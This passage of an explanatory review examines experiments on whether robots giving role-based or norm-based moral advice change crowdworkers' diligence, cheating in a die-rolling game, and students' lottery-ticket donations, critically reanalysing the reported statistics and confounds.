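Other research offers some evidence that reflection can matter apart from the time it takes. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* covers experiments in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, however long they deliberated. But those people were judging dilemmas, and doing that more carefully doesn't necessarily make someone better at a dull job.

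The exercise would also be hard to use outside an experiment, because few people would put up with a robot that made them write two short essays before going back to work. Wen and colleagues recognise this and suggest looking for shorter, less invasive exercises. Their results support their conclusion that designers should worry less about a robot's exact phrasing and more about what happens around the message.

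### What people wrote

The written answers are a more direct measure of whether role-based language makes people reflect. Two of the researchers went through the 60 usable responses and counted words about norms, words about roles, and verbs that indicate reflection.

People tended to repeat the robot's vocabulary. After the role-based reminder, they used an average of 2.1 role words and 0.8 norm words. After the norm-based one, they used 1.3 norm words and 0.6 role words. The evidence for this pattern was strong (a Bayes factor of 348), but the pattern isn't surprising, since the exercise asked people to comment on what the robot had said. They could have repeated the word "participant" without thinking about what it means to be a good one.

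By contrast, the measures of general reflection were higher after the norm-based reminder. People wrote more (Bayes factor 5.9) and used more reflection verbs (2.0 against 1.2), although the evidence for the difference in verbs was inconclusive (Bayes factor 1.7). The reported average lengths, 375 and 309 characters, seem inconsistent with a minimum of 300 characters for each of two answers, so the researchers may have mislabelled the unit. That wouldn't change which group wrote more.

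In their discussion, Wen and colleagues nevertheless say that role-based reminders were slightly better at encouraging moral reflection. The greater use of role words supports this, but the length of the answers and the verbs do not. Those two rough measures favour norm-based language, as the mindfulness scores did in the first experiment on refusals, contrary to what the group's theory predicts.

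These experiments don't test the claim that role-based language works better over months or years, because every measurement came within a single session. They also had no group that read the same reminders as plain text, so they can't show that the robot added anything. Wen and colleagues wanted to repeat the work in person, and Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) later used both kinds of message in a laboratory study of charitable giving.

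### Should a robot urge people to work harder?

Wen and colleagues warn that companies could use persuasive robots to push people into overwork, and that governments could use them to enforce harmful rules. They defend their own experiments by arguing that many crowdworkers already value careful work, so the robot appealed to a standard the workers held themselves.

That defence is reasonable for a small study that paid people $2.50 to count words, but it is weaker as a general principle. The evidence that crowdworkers hold this standard comes from their comments to the researchers who were paying them, so they had a reason to sound conscientious.

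Role-based language may also be easier for an employer to abuse. If a robot tells staff that they are obligated to stay late without pay, they can check their contracts and find that this is false. But they have nothing to check if it says that a good team member stays until the work is done, because whoever writes the robot's lines decides what "good" means.

Confucian role ethics treats a role as one side of a relationship. A good research participant provides careful data, and a good researcher pays fairly and doesn't waste people's time. The robot in these experiments reminded participants only of their own responsibilities.

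## Does role-based advice work when honesty or generosity costs money?

In the reminder experiments, doing the right thing took only some effort. The group also gave people a chance to lie for a bigger bonus, and in a later study asked students to give away lottery tickets. No advice from a robot clearly reduced cheating. Role-based advice reduced it once, when a human gave it. Students donated more after a robot's role-based advice than after its norm-based advice, but the statistical evidence is weak, and the study can't show whether either kind of advice increased donations compared with no advice.

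### A game that rewards lying

In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Kim, Wen and colleagues used a die-rolling game that economists devised to study dishonesty. Participants rolled a virtual die on a public website, as often as they liked, and reported their first roll. Rolls of one to five paid 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cents, and a six paid nothing. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, so anyone could claim a five without being caught.

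The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Before they rolled, a Nao robot on video told all of them that they shared a pool of 90 cents with the next participant, and that cheating would leave that person with less. The pool wasn't really shared, and the researchers paid the full 90 cents to everyone except those who reported a six, who got no bonus.

Three groups then heard a piece of advice from the robot:

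- The norm-based advice, which the researchers call "rule-based", came from deontological ethics: "cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior."
- The identity-based advice came from virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character rather than on single acts. The robot said that cheating "will make you a cheater".
- The role-based advice came from Confucian role ethics. The robot said that a "good MTurk community member" would not cheat for a bigger bonus "at the expense of other MTurkers".

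A control group heard no advice. Earlier research on advice between people had found that "Don't be a cheater" deters cheating better than "Don't cheat". Kim and colleagues therefore predicted that identity-based and role-based advice, but not norm-based advice, would keep people honest.

### How to detect lies without seeing the rolls

If everyone tells the truth, each number should make up about a sixth of the reports, or 17%. Extra fives are a sign of lying, although they don't show who lied. Suppose that everyone who really rolled a five reported it. Then the share of the other players who lied to get the top prize is

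(share reporting a five − 1/6) ÷ 5/6

Kim and colleagues didn't make this calculation, but their counts for the 199 people they analysed allow it:

| Advice | People | Reported a five | Reported a six | Estimated share who lied to get 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 18 (35%) | 5 (10%) | 22% |
| Norm-based | 53 | 20 (38%) | 3 (6%) | 25% |
| Identity-based | 48 | 23 (48%) | 2 (4%) | 38% |
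| Role-based | 47 | 20 (43%) | 2 (4%) | 31% |

The researchers tested these results with p-values instead of Bayes factors. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and by convention a result with a p-value below .05 is called "significant". All four groups reported significantly more fives than an honest group would. The three groups that heard advice reported slightly more fives than the control group, but none of these differences was significant.

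Kim and colleagues nevertheless saw preliminary evidence in favour of norm-based advice, because a smaller percentage of people claimed a five after it than after the other two kinds. This evidence is very weak. Twenty people claimed a five after each of the norm-based and role-based advice, and the percentages differ only because the norm-based group had six more people. A direct comparison of the two gives a p-value of about .6.

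They also tested whether each group's reports across all six numbers departed from an even spread. The departure was significant in the identity-based group (p = .02), but not in the control group (p = .18) or the norm-based group (p = .11). They count the role-based group's as significant too, but its p-value was .06. In any case, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ.

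### Did cultural orientation matter?

Kim and colleagues suspected that the best kind of advice depends on a person's values. After the game, participants rated 16 statements that measure four cultural orientations. Individualists value independence and collectivists value the group. Either can be "horizontal" (seeing people as equals) or "vertical" (accepting a hierarchy). For example, a vertical individualist would agree that "winning is everything".

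Across all four groups, vertical individualists claimed slightly larger bonuses (r = .17, p = .02), but this correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in bonuses. In the identity-based group the correlation was .28 (p = .05), and Kim and colleagues suggest that competitive people are especially resistant to identity-based advice. But that group had only 48 people, so the difference between .28 and .17 could easily be due to chance. Participants also answered the questionnaire after the game, so those who had just claimed 90 cents may have been more willing to agree that winning is everything.

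The prediction that matters most for role ethics failed. Kim and colleagues expected role-based advice to work best on strong collectivists because it stresses the group's interests, but among participants who received this advice, stronger collectivists claimed slightly more money, if anything (r = .17, p = .26). However, all the participants were in the United States, so the study compared individuals with different values, not people from different cultures.

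### Would people listen to a human?

The robot could have failed because of the advice it gave or because it was a robot. To find out which, the group repeated the game with 663 MTurk workers, who got their instructions and advice on video from either a Nao robot or a human. Each adviser had three advice groups and a control group, for a total of eight groups of about 80 people. The researchers also recorded each person's rolls, so they could identify individual cheats and no longer had to infer cheating from the overall pattern.

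None of the robot's advice had a significant effect. The human's role-based advice significantly reduced cheating, with an odds ratio of 0.38 (p = .0465) compared with seeing the human but hearing no advice. If 30% of people cheated without advice, for example, that ratio would mean about 14% cheated with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.95, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing.

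The analysis doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that people were unwilling to take moral advice from a robot, though it may be true. They compared each kind of advice with no advice, separately for the human and the robot, and did not report testing whether role-based advice worked better from one than from the other. The human result is also fragile, because the researchers tried three kinds of human advice and a standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below about .017.

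Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, paid people to write advice for players of a similar die-rolling game, and trained GPT-J, a language model primitive by today's standards, to write more of it. Advice to lie made players lie more, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest, whether a human or the model had written it. The players read the advice as text, and the writers could use any argument they liked, so this doesn't refute the result for role-based advice from a visible human. It does suggest that neither people nor machines can easily talk someone out of lying for money.

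### When people see the robot as moral

In *Can robot advisers encourage honesty?*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the same three kinds of robot advice in three studies. Again, they did not find that any of them deterred cheating, including the norm-based advice that had looked slightly promising in 2021. They also tried introducing the robot as having moral capacity, in case people had been unsure what to expect of it, but the advice still had no effect.

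Surprisingly, the more moral capacity people saw in the robot, the more likely they were to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to psychological reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting your freedom.

The link is only a correlation, and the researchers had not expected it, so it needs its own test. But it counts against the most obvious explanation for the robot's failure, that people ignore the robot because they think a machine knows nothing about right and wrong. In 2021, Kim and colleagues had themselves suggested that participants might not have accepted the robot as an authority. If the problem is reactance, making a robot seem more authoritative could make it worse.

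### Lottery tickets for fellow students

For the donation study, *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (2023), Kim, Wen and colleagues used a real encounter instead of video. Undergraduates at George Mason University came to a laboratory and spent about 15 minutes typing handwritten invoices into a computer. Each then learned they had earned nine lottery tickets for a $50 gift card. The researchers had promised that at least one participant in ten would win, so the nine tickets were worth about $5.

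Each student then sat facing a Pepper robot, which described a real fundraising event for Mason students with money or health problems. Pepper gave either norm-based or role-based advice to donate. It then said it would shut down so the student could decide in private, and lowered its head. Students marked the tickets they wanted to give away and put all nine into a closed box.

The researchers predicted that role-based advice would do better. They cited the crowdwork experiments, in which Wen and colleagues had found one advantage in accuracy for a role-based reminder. The 61 students they analysed behaved as predicted, donating a median of seven tickets after role-based advice and four after norm-based advice.

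The gap between the medians makes the effect look more certain than it is. The one-tailed p-value was .048, just under the .05 threshold. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which is legitimate when the researchers have made a prediction, but the more common two-tailed test would give about .10. Donations also varied a lot within each group. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who heard role-based advice would have given more about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the advice made no difference.

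The experiment also had no group that heard about the event without advice, so the role-based advice may have raised donations, or the norm-based advice may have lowered them. Kim and colleagues think that norm-based advice may have put some students off. If so, the practical lesson would be to avoid lecturing people about principles, and it would remain unknown whether talking about roles helps.

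### Why did students who felt close to others give less?

After donating, students chose one of seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost fully overlapping, to show how close they felt to other students at Mason. Those who felt closer tended to give less (r = −.29, p = .02), though Kim and colleagues had expected them to give more.

The whole pattern came from the students who heard norm-based advice. Among them the correlation was −.61 (p = .0003), which is very strong for a study of this kind. After role-based advice it was almost zero (.009). Comparing the two correlations gives a p-value of about .008, so the difference between them is better supported than the difference in donations. But the researchers looked for it only after their prediction had failed.

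They suggest that the small donations caused the reports of closeness, rather than the reverse. Students who had kept most of their tickets may have felt bad and then said they were close to their fellow students to restore their self-image. Psychologists call this moral cleansing. This explanation fits the order of events, since the question about closeness came last, but it doesn't explain why the same thing didn't happen after role-based advice. At least a quarter of the students in that group gave roughly three tickets or fewer, and they had just heard that a responsible friend would donate, so they had at least as much reason to feel bad.

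Alternatively, students who already felt close to their peers may have found the norm-based advice cold. Someone who would gladly help a classmate may dislike hearing that "every human is obligated" to follow principles of morality. This explanation would fit the Confucian view that people learn morality through relationships. It is as speculative as the moral cleansing explanation, and testing either would require measuring closeness before the robot speaks.

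### Was it the role or the rest of the message?

In both the cheating and the donation studies, the role-based advice did more than appeal to a role. In the die-rolling game, the robot also mentioned that cheating comes "at the expense of other MTurkers", and the norm-based and identity-based advice had nothing similar. This may not have mattered much in 2021, because the robot had already told everyone, including the control group, that cheating would hurt the next player. But that warning meant the control group had also heard a moral argument, so the study could only measure the effect of adding a second one.

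The mention of other workers could still explain why the human's role-based advice worked. People may be embarrassed when another person tells them they are taking money from their peers, even if no one mentions being a good community member. The group could have tested this with norm-based advice that also mentioned other workers, such as "cheating at the expense of other workers is wrong".

The identity-based advice is not a fair test of virtue ethics either, because the robot threatened people with a bad label, "cheater", whereas the role-based advice gave them a good example. Saying that an honest person would not cheat would have been a closer match.

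The donation messages differ even more. In the role-based one, Pepper said that the person in need could be "your friend, a friend of your friend, or a fellow Patriot" (a nickname for Mason students). In the norm-based one, Pepper mentioned only "people who are in need". The role-based message was also about 30 words longer. People tend to give more to members of their own group, so mentioning friends could have raised donations even if participants didn't think about what the role of a student requires.

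A defender of role ethics could fairly answer, as a matter of philosophy, that a role is a relationship, so it makes no sense to remove the friends from the message. The experiment could still have mentioned friends in both versions. Kim and colleagues recognise a related danger, that role-based advice might encourage students to favour their university if they had to divide money between it and outsiders.

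### Why might a robot encourage giving but not honesty?

The donation result and the failures on cheating conflict less than they seem to. The cheating studies mainly tested whether advice works better than no advice, while the donation study compared only two kinds of advice. A robot's role-based advice could lead to larger donations than its norm-based advice without either working better than no advice. The donation result also only just reached significance, so there may be no real difference between the two kinds of advice.

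If the difference is real, it may be because Pepper was in the room. After the 2021 study, Kim and colleagues suggested that a face-to-face conversation might make a robot more persuasive. A study of longer contact offers some support for this. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half shifted towards their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and it made no difference whether the assistant was a robot or a human. Most of those cadets shifted again when they received the opposite recommendation. But the cadets could change their answers without losing any money, unlike someone who has to turn down 90 cents.

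A robot might also influence people by making them feel watched. In her doctoral thesis, Petisca found that a robot that only gazed at people inhibited cheating, while one that made small talk did not. Feeling watched can't fully explain the donations, because Pepper had lowered its head before the students decided. More importantly, Pepper was there for both kinds of advice, so its presence could explain why students listened at all, but it can't alone explain why the role-based advice did better.

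The students' real community is a more plausible explanation, because only the role-based advice appealed to it. Mason students share a campus and may well know someone the event would help. MTurk workers are mostly strangers to one another, and many may not see "good MTurk community member" as a role they have. The next player was also anonymous, whereas Confucian role ethics centres on friends and relatives. Yet the human adviser used the same phrase about the MTurk community, apparently with some success, so a weak community can't be the whole explanation.

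The kind of request may matter too. People already know that lying for money is wrong, so advice against it tells them nothing new and may imply that the adviser suspects them. There is no obviously right number of tickets to give away out of nine, so advice has more room to change someone's mind. Pepper also began both messages by telling students that the choice was "entirely up to you". If a robot's advice on cheating fails because it provokes reactance, this reminder that students were free to choose could have prevented that reaction here.

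The researchers could separate these explanations by having Mason students play the die-rolling game with Pepper in the room and by asking MTurk workers to donate part of a bonus after hearing advice on video. Both experiments would need a control group that hears no advice.
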